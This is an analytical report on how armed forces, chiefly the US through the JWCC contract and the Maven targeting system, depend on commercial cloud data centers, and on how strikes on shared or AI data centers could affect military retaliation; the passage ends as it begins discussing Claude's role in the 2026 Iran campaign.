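# Military dependence on commercial cloud and the targeting of shared data centers

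## Cloud computing, military dependence and retaliation: the basics

Commercial cloud is computing, storage and software that a customer rents from a company that owns or runs the data centers. A few very large sellers, known as hyperscale providers, include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Armed forces now use their services for planning, intelligence, logistics and, more recently, AI models. The data centers that hold this work are large and fixed, and they have already been attacked. In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Gulf (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

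A state might bomb a rival's AI data centers to slow the rival's AI work. If the same buildings run the software used to find targets and move ammunition, the raid may also damage the rival's ability to fight back, and the rival may have to treat it as the start of a general war. If the military work runs elsewhere, or can move within minutes, the raid destroys some very expensive chips but doesn't affect the rival's missiles. Which outcome is more likely depends largely on how cloud engineers spread work across buildings.

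### One application, from the user to the server

An army might use a fuel-planning program that shows how much fuel each depot holds and proposes convoys. The program, its data and the computing it needs make up a workload. When a supply officer opens the program on a laptop, the request travels over a network to a region, which is a group of data centers in one area that the cloud provider offers as a unit. The region contains several availability zones, each with one or more data centers that have their own power and networking. According to *Availability Zones*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the zones of a region lie up to about 100 km apart. At that distance, one flood or power cut should not reach two zones, but new data can still pass between them in a few milliseconds.

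Inside the region, a load balancer, which shares out incoming requests, passes the officer's request to a server in one of the zones. The server looks up the depot in a database. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes a typical arrangement in which a primary database takes all the changes and a standby in a different zone is ready to replace it. The server sends the answer back to the laptop, and the officer never learns which building it came from.

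Now a missile destroys the zone with the primary database. The servers there stop passing the load balancer's routine health checks, so the load balancer sends requests to the other zones. The database service makes the standby database the new primary and points the program to it. Moving a workload to other equipment or another site when the original fails is called failover. If the engineers set it up properly, the officer sees a few failed requests and carries on working.

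Losing the whole region is much worse. The system must then fail over to another region, perhaps in another country, because the standby database inside the lost region is no help. The second region must already hold the software and a copy of the data, it must have free servers, and the army's network must be able to reach them. If the attack cuts the officer's own link, no distant region will help. For that case armies want computing at the tactical edge, which means equipment that deployed forces carry or keep near them and that can work without a link to a distant data center. A rugged server in a command vehicle, loaded with last night's stock figures, would let the officer keep planning convoys, though the figures would become more out of date by the hour.

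### The spare-capacity condition

Failover within a region works only if the surviving zones have room. Take N equal zones, each in use at a share u of its capacity. Counting one zone's full capacity as 1, the total load is Nu. After the loss of k zones, N − k units of capacity remain, and the survivors can carry the load only if

Nu / (N − k) ≤ 1, which is the same as u ≤ 1 − k/N.

With three zones, surviving the loss of one requires 3u/2 ≤ 1, so each zone may run at no more than two thirds of capacity. Surviving the loss of two requires 3u ≤ 1, so the limit is one third. AWS applies the two-thirds rule to its own services, running each of three zones at 66 percent of the load its engineers have tested it for. AWS's *Zonal services* gives the example of a workload that needs six servers. The customer deploys nine, three in each zone, and so pays for 50 percent more than the workload requires.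 To survive the loss of two zones, the customer would need six servers in every zone.

| Zones | Zones lost | Highest safe use of each zone | Servers deployed for work that needs six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 18 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 12 |

Commercial systems commonly have enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one zone. If three zones each run at two thirds of capacity and two fail, the third faces twice the load it can handle. The AWS guide lists the events that should not affect two zones at once: power and water failures, cut fiber, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes, and floods. Distance between zones makes it unlikely that one such accident will hit two of them, but it protects much less against an attacker, who picks targets. Amazon reported two of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates impaired on March 2, 2026, in a notice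 quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026).

The condition is a minimum, and it may not be enough in wartime. Demand may rise. If the load on three zones at two thirds of capacity grows by a fifth, losing one zone leaves the other two with 20 percent more work than they can carry. Services also depend on one another. AWS calculates that when one of three zones is faulty, a request that passes through two services, each spread over all three zones, has only a 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 chance of avoiding the fault. For n services the chance is (2/3)^n, or about 13 percent for five. This calculation applies to faults that health checks miss. A load balancer can detect that a destroyed building is down and route around it, but a building with water in the server halls and unsteady power may still answer some requests correctly while corrupting others, so health checks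 may not catch the fault.

However, the operator of a shared data center, one that serves both civilian and military users, need not preserve every customer's work. If military workloads fill a tenth of each of three zones, they would fill three tenths of a single zone, so one surviving zone could easily run them all if the operator is able and willing to drop other customers.

Spare capacity cannot replace data that nobody copied. If the only copy of the depot records was in the destroyed zone, the fuel program restarts in another zone with an empty database. Providers such as AWS make customers responsible for backing up and replicating their own data. Within a region, a program can copy synchronously, meaning that it does not treat a change as complete until a second zone also holds it. Over longer distances the wait grows, so engineers usually let the remote copy lag. A strike then destroys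 the last few seconds of changes, or the last day's if the remote copy is a nightly backup. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that six months after the Gulf strikes Amazon gave up on restoring data held only in one of the Emirati zones, although most customers had by then resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies.

### Sites for ordinary work, for training and for inference

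The data centers described so far are ordinary ones, which run many small independent workloads such as websites, email and business applications. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* contrasts them with the company's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where hundreds of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) work as one machine.

Such a machine suits training, the process of building an AI model. Thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and must stay synchronized as they exchange results, so a few slow ones delay the whole job, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains. Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, is far easier to divide because copies of the model can serve different users from different places. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts typical inference deployments at 10 to 30 megawatts each,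 many of them in and around cities.

A training cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs about 150 megawatts of power. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write that clusters of over 100,000 GPUs require 150,000 megawatts, which is too high by a factor of a thousand. Each chip would then draw 1.5 megawatts, and a single cluster would draw more than the 100 gigawatts of growth they expect from data centers worldwide by 2030. Tom's Hardware reported an approved supply of 150 megawatts for the 100,000 GPUs at Colossus, the site that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, and cited experts who estimated the need at 155. Anthropic, the AI company that has since rented the whole site, now called Colossus 1, gives a figure of more than 300 megawatts for over 220,000 GPUs, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Denser equipment draws somewhat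 more. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives 140 kilowatts per rack of up to 72 GPUs, and at that rate 100,000 chips would need about 190 megawatts before cooling.

The largest of these sites are few and growing fast. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that physics forces this concentration. Light in glass fiber travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If signals must make a round trip in that time, the two farthest chips can be at most 100 km apart, so the cluster must fit in a circle with a 50 km radius. The paper concludes from this that frontier training cannot spread across distant data centers at all.

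Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated optical network because, it reports, large training jobs were outgrowing any single facility. Developers can keep time-sensitive traffic inside one site and send the rest between sites. Destroying one campus might therefore shrink and delay a training run without ending it, if a recent copy of the partly trained model was saved elsewhere. But the Atlanta site is more vulnerable to power loss than an ordinary data center. Microsoft chose it for its reliable grid power and left out on-site generators and battery backup for the GPUs, so damage to the power supply alone could stop them.

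A training site can take over inference more easily than inference sites can take over training. For example, xAI built Colossus 1 in 2024, and in May 2026 Anthropic took it on to answer requests from users of its chatbot Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). Scattered inference sites are a poor substitute for a large training cluster because they lack the fast network between chips, though they can do jobs that need little data exchange, such as generating synthetic data for training. Ordinary cloud sites cannot train a large model, but some can run inference because operators are refitting conventional data centers with a mix of processors, as Vogt and Kollars note. The fuel-planning program would gain little from a hall full of GPUs because it needs ordinary processors, storage and its own records.

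*AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) finds that only some AI inference can move to distant regions, because interactive requests have to run near the user to keep the delay short. That limit reflects what commercial users will tolerate. In a war, an intelligence analyst would probably accept an extra second or two for a summary of intercepted messages, but a system that steers an interceptor could not work with that delay.

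Bombing a training site mainly deprives the victim of its next model. The models its forces already use are finished files, and any site with a copy and enough suitable chips can run them. Current operations suffer if the bombed site was also running those models, or if its loss leaves too few chips to meet demand.

### Retaliation, and strikes meant to prevent it

A retaliatory asset is anything a state needs to strike back after being attacked. Examples include missiles, their crews, the radio link that carries the order, and targeting software if the crews have no other way to find targets. A disarming strike is an attack meant to remove the victim's ability to retaliate. A denial strike is meant to stop a project or capability, such as a training run, and to leave the victim's ability to retaliate intact.

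Both definitions depend on the attacker's intent, which the victim can only guess. A government that has just lost a data center sees only the damage and which services have failed. If the building hosted military work as well as an AI project, the attacker could not hit the AI project without also threatening the military work. Strategists call this entanglement. It is also hard to tell from outside who is using a building, and there may be several users. Epoch AI's list gives three for Colossus 2, the successor to the first Memphis site.

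How much reliance on commercial cloud matters depends on the form the retaliation takes. Nuclear retaliation uses a small number of weapons and target plans prepared in peacetime, and the order may have to get through within minutes. Nuclear states have built dedicated warning and communication systems for that purpose, so losing a rented data center should disrupt a launch less than it disrupts the intelligence and maintenance work around it. The details are secret, so this is a presumption that evidence about a particular country could overturn.

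Conventional retaliation, with aircraft, missiles, drones or ground forces, can go on for months. It uses up fuel, spare parts and munitions and requires new targets every day, and managing supplies and finding targets are the sort of work that armed forces put in the cloud. Losing data centers does not by itself prevent this kind of retaliation, because a state that needs a week to restore its planning software can strike in the second week. Ukrainian drones took out three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026 in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

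Although cyber retaliation consists of computing, it often needs only a modest amount, and operators can work from rented machines in a third country. They cannot quickly replace their tools or the access they have already gained to the rival's networks. If the only record of these was in the destroyed data center, they have to start again. Operators who rely on AI models to find flaws and write attack code also need somewhere to run them.

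### Four questions about any case

Whether a strike on a particular data center would weaken retaliation comes down to four questions:

1. Where does the military work run?
2. How much depends on it in wartime?
3. How soon can the armed forces replace it?
4. Does retaliation need it?

A contract between a ministry and a cloud company does not establish where military systems run, how much the military depends on them, or how quickly they could be replaced. It may cover a public region that the ministry shares with banks and shops, isolated buildings reserved for the ministry, or servers at the tactical edge, and a strike would affect these very differently. Peacetime use is also a weak guide to wartime dependence. Analysts may be able to manage without an AI model that saves them hours every day if they can return to the old method, but aircraft may be grounded without a routine database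 of spare parts. Replacing a lost system can take minutes if failover is in place, or weeks if the data survived but no servers are free, and data that nobody copied may be lost permanently.

Suppose the army runs the fuel-planning program in one cloud region and sends a nightly backup to another. If a fire destroys the data centers in the first region, depots go back to telephones and spreadsheets, convoys run late, and engineers restore the program in three days with one day's records missing. A missile brigade that has already fueled its launchers and been assigned targets can still fire on the night of the fire, but an armored division due to counterattack on the second day may have to wait.

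## The Pentagon's cloud contract and its classified regions

The US Department of Defense buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle through four parallel contracts called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). The Pentagon has released much of the contract text, including rules on how many data centers each company must have and how far apart they must be. It has released far less about which military systems use those data centers.

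### From one supplier to four

The Pentagon first tried to buy cloud services from a single company through the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, which was to run for up to ten years and cost up to $10 billion. In its *Statement of Objectives* for JEDI, the Department of Defense asked for services at all classification levels, from bases at home to units with no outside connection. In June 2019 the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, warned that more delay would harm troops and hinder the plans of the combatant commands (Eversden 2019, *Massive Pentagon cloud contract could be awarded soon*). The Pentagon chose Microsoft that October, but Amazon sued and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021. The forces then managed without a department-wide cloud contract until the end of 2022, so Deasy's warning is stronger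 evidence that planners wanted such a contract than that they needed it.

In December 2022 the Pentagon signed a cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Demarest, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*, 2022). Amazon's copy, the WHS Acquisition Directorate's *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), sets a shared ceiling of $9 billion and guarantees each company only $100,000. Any spending above that depends on orders from individual military offices.

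Perez, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, gives the latest total from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs JWCC. It was more than $3.9 billion by the end of the fiscal year in September 2025, or about 43 percent of the ceiling. AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*, a 2026 article from an association for military communications, reports over 200 orders. It also gives their lifetime value as "just over $7 million", which must be an error, since that would average about $35,000 an order. A new order takes an average of 45 business days, or nine weeks. A unit that lost its provider and had no order with another would need a faster process, though the Pentagon would presumably find one in a war.

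The ordering period began on December 8, 2022, and will end on December 7, 2027, if the Pentagon uses the last option year. DISA is already buying a successor, the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace. DISA's *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)* (2026) divides it into three contracts, one for hyperscale providers, one for software and smaller infrastructure companies, and one for small businesses and newcomers. The hyperscale contract has a $21.6 billion ceiling and a ten-year ordering period, and offers were due on October 6, 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability UCM Core IDIQ*. DISA wants to add companies to the present four, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (2026). In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation*,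 a DISA official said the new arrangement would replace JWCC after an overlap.

### What the Impact Levels keep apart

The Defense Department grades cloud services by Impact Level, according to how sensitive the data in them may be. The levels in use are 2, 4, 5 and 6, because the department merged 1 and 3 into adjacent levels. Its Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide sets the rules for each level, and much of the difference is in which other customers the military may share machines with. Customers are logically separate when software keeps their data apart on the same hardware, and physically separate when they use different hardware.

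Level 2 covers public information and other low-sensitivity data. A military program at this level can share servers with any commercial customer, and users can reach it over the internet.

Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as medical records or export-controlled designs. Logical separation is still enough, but the company must give stronger proof that it works, and traffic goes through a monitored gateway to the Pentagon's unclassified network.

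Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information and unclassified national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for commanding forces. The guide calls for physical separation from non-federal customers, but federal agencies may share machines with one another. The separation is between servers, so a company can provide it with dedicated machines in a building that also holds commercial ones.

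Level 6 covers data classified Secret. Its servers and storage handle only Secret work and connect to SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network, not to the internet. Different Secret programs may share machines. Top Secret work is above the highest level on the scale and runs on separate equipment with its own network.

Officials designed these levels to stop data from leaking, not to measure resistance to bombs. A missile that destroys a server hall destroys all the machines in it, whether they are separated logically or physically. Most of the JWCC workload is at levels 6 and 5, the program's manager told AFCEA, so most of it runs on hardware that the general public does not use.

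### Three data centers at every level

The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* required each company to offer unclassified services at the time of award, Secret services within 60 days and Top Secret services within 180. Within 18 months, by June 2024, each company had to have at least three data centers at each level, able to operate independently. Two of the three had to be at least 400 miles (about 640 km) apart, on separate power grids, and inside US customs territory, which means the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The work statement refers to the Energy Department's map of interconnections for what counts as a separate grid. The mainland has three large ones, the Eastern, the Western and the Texas grid, so a blackout on one should leave a site running on another.

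This distance is much greater than that between the zones of an ordinary region, so copying takes longer. A signal takes at least 6.4 milliseconds to travel 640 km of fiber and back. That delay on each change would barely affect the fuel-planning program, but it might badly slow a busy database that makes thousands of changes one after another, and its engineers may prefer to let the remote copy lag behind.

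The companies have to make failover possible, but the military customer has to set it up. Every data center must be able to copy its work automatically to any other at the same level, and the company must supply tools for arranging redundancy against the loss of a whole site. If a program office does not use the tools, or does not pay for a second copy, it can lose its program when one building is lost, even though the company has met every requirement.

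The work statement also sets no figure for the spare capacity that failover needs. Capacity may be harder to add at classified sites than at commercial ones, because classified sites can't borrow a company's ordinary servers, which are outside their encryption. The contract also excludes "reserved instances" from the standard catalog, though the Pentagon may consider them order by order. These are advance commitments to a set amount of computing, mostly bought for the discount, though some kinds also guarantee that the servers will be available. Unless an order provides for some form of reserved capacity, a program that fails over has no guarantee of finding available servers, and everyone else from the lost site will be looking for them at the same time.

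Moving to a different company is slower still. The work statement makes each company explain how it would hand over data in four test sizes, from 100 gigabytes to 100 exabytes. It also requires each company to have at least 40 gigabits per second of capacity to the Pentagon's network on every continent except Antarctica. If a customer had that whole minimum link to itself, the transfers would take these times:

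| Data to move | Time at 40 gigabits per second |
| --- | --- |
| 100 gigabytes | 20 seconds |
| 100 terabytes | 5.6 hours |
| 100 petabytes | 231 days |
| 100 exabytes | 634 years |

Real links between large data centers can be many times faster, and no armed force would move everything at once. But a petabyte-scale archive of drone video has to be copied to a second site before an attack. A supply program's records could be moved within hours afterward, but only if the site that held them still exists. Even once the data has been moved, engineers may have to rewrite parts of a program to run it on the new company's services, and JWCC does not cover migration work.

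### The classified regions

A classified region is a cloud region that a provider has built on isolated networks for secret government work. Amazon, which has run them the longest, opened a Top Secret region for the intelligence agencies in the eastern United States in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017. It added a second Top Secret region in 2021, more than 1,000 miles from the first, and announced a second Secret region, in the west, in 2025. Microsoft has three Secret regions, which it describes as over 500 miles apart, and made its Top Secret cloud generally available in 2021. Both companies give distances greater than the contract's 400 miles.

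Google entered this market later and with a different kind of product, a version of its cloud that runs with no connection to the internet or to Google's public cloud. It announced authorization for Secret and Top Secret work in April 2024. The JWCC deadline for Top Secret services was June 2023, but that deadline applied to the service and its paperwork, and the government's approval could come later. Oracle runs isolated regions for defense and intelligence customers at both levels. In practice, JWCC offered fewer than four real options for Top Secret work for its first year or more.

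None of the companies publishes the street addresses of these regions, how many buildings or how much spare capacity each region has, or which customers have a working copy in a second region.

### What a classified site can share with a commercial one

The work statement allows classified and unclassified data centers to share a location if the classified one meets the security rules for such facilities. A company could therefore comply by putting its classified data center in a guarded hall on a commercial campus.

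The contract also sets the boundary of the reserved equipment at the encryption devices that traffic passes through when it leaves a classified site. Those devices and everything behind them are classified infrastructure, and the company needs approval before it lets anyone outside the Defense Department use it. Equipment on the unclassified side may also serve other customers, so the encrypted data can travel through the same routers and fiber as commercial traffic. An eavesdropper would get nothing readable, but someone who cuts the fiber or wrecks the router room cuts off the Secret-level customer along with the commercial ones, unless the site has another route out.

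The only stated rule on electricity is that two of a company's sites must be on different grids, so a classified hall may share a substation, generators and cooling plant with its commercial neighbors. The company can use infrastructure it doesn't own if the owner grants unrestricted physical access and the power to make rapid changes. The owner must also give the government at least 120 days' notice before ending the agreement. Staff who work on Secret and Top Secret services need clearances at the matching level, so after an attack a company could not simply send in engineers from its commercial sites.

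The overlap is clearest in software. The Pentagon wants its classified users to have what commercial customers have, so it requires each company to submit new products for every level within 30 days of their commercial release. It also requires a one-way channel that carries security updates from less classified systems to more classified ones, including updates to the software the company uses to manage its cloud. The isolated regions therefore run much the same code as the public ones, with the same flaws as well as the fixes that engineers developed for millions of commercial customers. A bad update could affect sites 1,000 miles apart, which a single missile could not do.

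It is not public whether any classified region shares a building or a power supply with a large commercial AI site. Sharing is unlikely at the biggest training campuses, because Amazon's and Microsoft's first classified regions are years older than sites such as Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, and the companies had to have all three JWCC data centers in place by mid-2024. This evidence will weaken as the classified regions become AI sites themselves. The work statement already requires specialized AI chips at every level, and in November 2025 Amazon announced up to $50 billion of AI and supercomputing capacity, nearly 1.3 gigawatts, for its Top Secret, Secret and other government regions. In future, an attacker who wanted to slow American military AI could find it in the same regions as the Secret-level planning software.

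The Pentagon knows much more than outsiders do. Each company must report every month what percentage of its total use and capacity the military accounts for, and how many processor cores are in use and how many are free in each availability zone. Anyone with those reports could work out whether the surviving sites have room. The Department of Defense has published the reporting requirement but not the numbers.

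### Keeping the data in the United States

American defense procurement rules also require cloud providers to keep government data in the 50 states, the District of Columbia or the outlying areas of the United States (Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or DFARS, subpart 239.76). The rule does not apply to data on the Defense Department's own premises, which can be anywhere in the world. The official responsible for authorizing a system can also permit another location, in which case the contracting officer must tell the company in writing.

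An ordinary commercial region in Europe, Asia or the Gulf should not hold the Pentagon's data without approval. The Amazon sites that Iranian drones damaged in March 2026 were in such regions. This rule makes it less likely that the sites held American military records, but exceptions are possible and need not be public. Deployed forces also rely on allied governments, ports and freight companies, whose own records the rule doesn't cover. For example, an American convoy may have to wait for fuel if its supplier's ordering system was in a damaged region.

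The rule makes forces overseas depend on long-distance links. If the data is in Virginia and the headquarters is in Germany or Japan, every request crosses an ocean, and an enemy can interrupt the work by cutting cables or jamming satellites without touching a data center. The exemption for military premises allows data to be stored on bases closer to those forces. DISA has its own cloud, Stratus, and ten data centers in the United States and abroad, and it is installing Stratus at overseas sites to help serve the European, Indo-Pacific and Central commands, as Perez reports. These sites shorten the link but put the servers closer to the fighting. Guam counts as the United States for the data rule because it is an outlying area, but it is within range of Chinese missiles and outside the customs territory where JWCC's two widely spaced sites must be.

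Most of the regions that hold the Pentagon's commercial cloud data are in the United States. An attacker would have to bomb the country to reach them, which raises the stakes of a strike.

### Computing at the tactical edge

JWCC defines the tactical edge as everything forward of the point where a deployed unit's network joins the Pentagon's main one. Each company must offer at least one device that a soldier can carry or mount on a vehicle and that passes the military's tests for heat, shock and other harsh conditions. It must also offer a transportable data center for places such as aircraft carriers, airfields and division headquarters. The government supplies the data center's power and transport.

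These devices must keep working when the connection is poor or absent, losing only functions that need a live link. They must be able to analyze data offline, and users must be able to train and run AI models on them. While there is a connection, the user chooses which data to synchronize, in which direction, in what order and with how much of the bandwidth. A unit can, for example, synchronize data on ammunition stocks before email so that it has the more useful data if the connection drops.

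Two isolated headquarters working from old copies of the same records might both assign the last pallet of shells, and someone would have to reconcile the records afterwards. Replacing a device lost in the Pacific could also be slow, because the companies deliver only within the continental United States and the replacement would have to wait for military transport. The equipment gives off heat, noise and radio signals, which the companies must measure so that units can limit what an enemy detects.

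All this describes what the forces can order. The work statement does not specify how many devices a brigade should own or how many days it should be able to fight without a cloud region. The companies report device orders and losses to the government, but the totals are not public.

The wording of the draft for the successor contract is weak evidence that the Pentagon changed its plans after the strikes in the Gulf. The draft puts new emphasis on disconnected operation and resilience, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing* (2026). It calls for services that survive "catastrophic failure of portions of the infrastructure", which DefenseScoop notes could happen if an enemy physically destroyed American structures. The original JWCC work statement contains the same phrase and also includes portable devices, transportable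 data centers and mock attacks by government hackers.

### Which systems run there

DefenseScoop describes JWCC as supporting operational, intelligence and enterprise work, which covers nearly all military work. Available information about the orders is more specific about who is buying than about which systems are involved. Smith reported in *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* (2026) that the Navy's cloud office, Neptune, placed orders with all four companies in June 2026. Earlier Navy orders with Google and Oracle covered links between different companies' clouds, authorization at level 6, and edge equipment with no outside connection, according to GovCon Wire. The Army placed large orders in 2024 or 2025, and the Air Force has been joining the contract, but DISA declined to give Perez a count of orders by service.

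Some important cloud work falls outside JWCC. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes fuel, food and spare parts for the forces, is seeking commercial cloud hosting for its main business system. The separate seven-year contract is worth up to $903 million, as Edwards reported in *DLA Seeks Offers for $903M ERP Cloud Hosting Support IDIQ* (2026). This is a clearer example of a logistics system depending on rented computing than anything DISA has disclosed about JWCC. The CIA has its own cloud contract for the intelligence agencies, with the same four companies and IBM, and the Pentagon buys Maven, its AI software for finding targets, under other agreements. JWCC spending therefore understates how much the American military relies on these companies.

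The largest gap in the public record concerns recovery plans. Officials have not said which command or intelligence systems have a live copy in a second region, how long each would take to switch, or what staff would use in the meantime. The program's manager, quoted by AFCEA, says tabletop exercises with the military's cyber defense command have improved resilience. In these exercises, people talk through their response to an imagined event. That can expose a missing phone number or an unclear chain of authority, but it can't show whether a database will restart 640 km away under full load.

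The public record does not show whether any part of nuclear command, or of the intelligence and maintenance work around it, depends on these regions either.

### Does using four companies spread the risk?

The argument that JWCC makes the forces harder to disable rests on the number of data centers and the distance between them. If no two companies share a site, four companies with three Secret-level data centers each would have at least 12, spread over at least two power grids. Before JWCC, the department had bought what the work statement calls "one-off" clouds, which did not connect with each other, and few individual offices could have paid for three separate sites. The companies also use different software, so a flaw that stops Microsoft's cloud would not necessarily stop Oracle's. DISA's own data centers remain an alternative to all four.

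The counterargument is that most programs each use only one company's cloud, so the other three companies could not help them if it failed. The armed forces also now rely on a few large organizations for work that used to be spread across many separate server rooms. Those rooms were often badly run, but an attacker had to find and break into or disable each one. An intruder who took control of one company's management software could reach many military programs at once, even at sites that no single bomb could hit together.

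Which case is stronger depends on how program offices use the four suppliers. Suppose that each of two companies has a 90 percent chance of still working after an attack, and that their failures are independent. A program with a complete copy at both companies has a 99 percent chance of surviving, compared with 90 percent if it used only one. But a program that keeps its data with one company and its login service with the other needs both to work, so its chance falls to 81 percent. The Navy's orders for links between clouds could lead to either arrangement, because a connection that carries backup copies also lets engineers build one program out of parts from several companies.

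Physical attack looks like the weaker threat to the system as a whole. To shut down Secret-level work at all four companies, a rival would have to find and destroy a dozen or more undisclosed sites across the United States, and a rival willing to do that would already be in a general war. A single program is much easier to disable if its office never paid for a second copy. A raid on one large American AI campus would probably leave most of the department's classified work running, but the attacker could not rule out that some of it was inside, because the addresses are secret and shared locations are permitted.

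## AI models in American targeting and planning

The Pentagon rarely discloses which programs run in its classified cloud regions, but officials have openly discussed one large system, the Maven Smart System. Analysts and commanders use Maven to find targets, choose weapons and, increasingly, track supplies. AWS hosts it, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. American forces used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in late February 2026, so there is some wartime evidence of how much they depend on it.

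### From sensor data to a proposed target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) that the government owns the platform Palantir developed.

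If a drone films a missile launcher, the video enters Maven along with satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and written reports. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model, trained to recognize objects in images, picks out the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or rejects the label. Maven then lists the aircraft or artillery that could attack the launcher and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one, the chain of command approves the request, and the order goes out from the same software. Maven has been able to pass missions directly to the Army's artillery fire-control system since 2023, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. After the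 strike, new images show whether the launcher is still there.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. Analysts can use them to ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Palantir software connects Maven to whichever language models are available on the network.

The data platform, the vision models and the language model are separate pieces of software, and losing each would have a different effect. Analysts would still have the map and the vision models' yellow boxes if they lost the language model, but the language model would have no current data if the data platform went down.

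Neither Amazon nor the Pentagon has said publicly which cloud region hosts Maven. Until October 2026 Marines could reach it only over the Secret-level SIPRNet, and other users work on the top-secret network. The main copies are therefore probably in Amazon's classified regions in the United States, thousands of miles from the commercial sites that Iran hit. But some of the computing is closer to the fighting. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that his office was installing Maven-linked servers with forward units under Central Command.

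### Users, speed and staff

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command uses it, citing a memo that gave the program a permanent place in the budget. NATO uses it too, and Poland has bought it for $300 million, according to Udinmwen's *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (2026).

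Many of those accounts get little use. An admiral said in Hvylya's *130 Sites, 1 Billion Detections* that Central Command had 13,000 accounts, but only 2,500 people, or 19 percent, logged in at least a few times a week. If that share held everywhere, about 19,000 of 100,000 users would log in that often.

Several sources compare targeting with and without Maven. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, compared an Army cell in exercises with the best-known targeting cell of the Iraq war. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports how long targeting took in exercises, and Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* reports the number of targets. Stanley's figure comes from the Iran campaign.

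| What the figure measures | Without Maven | With Maven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the targeting cell | more than 2,000 | about 20 |
| Targeting process in exercises | 12 hours | under a minute |
| Synchronizing targeting at Central Command | weeks | hours |
| Targets in a day | 100 | 5,000 |

The most widely repeated figure is that 20 people matched the performance of an earlier cell in Iraq with 2,000 staff. The evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Probasco's team interviewed people who worked on the system and watched one exercise, and the 20 people achieved this in a drill, without an enemy shooting at them or jamming their links. Probasco also writes loosely that the Iraq cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff, so that number may include supporting analysts whose counterparts in the exercise sat elsewhere. The Army's stated goal of 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour would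 require each of the 20 people to make one every 72 seconds.

The times in the table measure different steps. A process that takes less than a minute leaves little time for a lawyer's review and a commander's careful thought, while synchronizing targets across a theater requires several headquarters to agree. The table supports the claim that Maven saves a great deal of labor, but its rows should not be multiplied together.

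### What Claude did in the Iran campaign

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model (the industry's term for the most capable general models) on the Pentagon's classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to those networks. Two days before the bombing began, Anthropic's chief executive described Claude as extensively deployed for work such as intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026).

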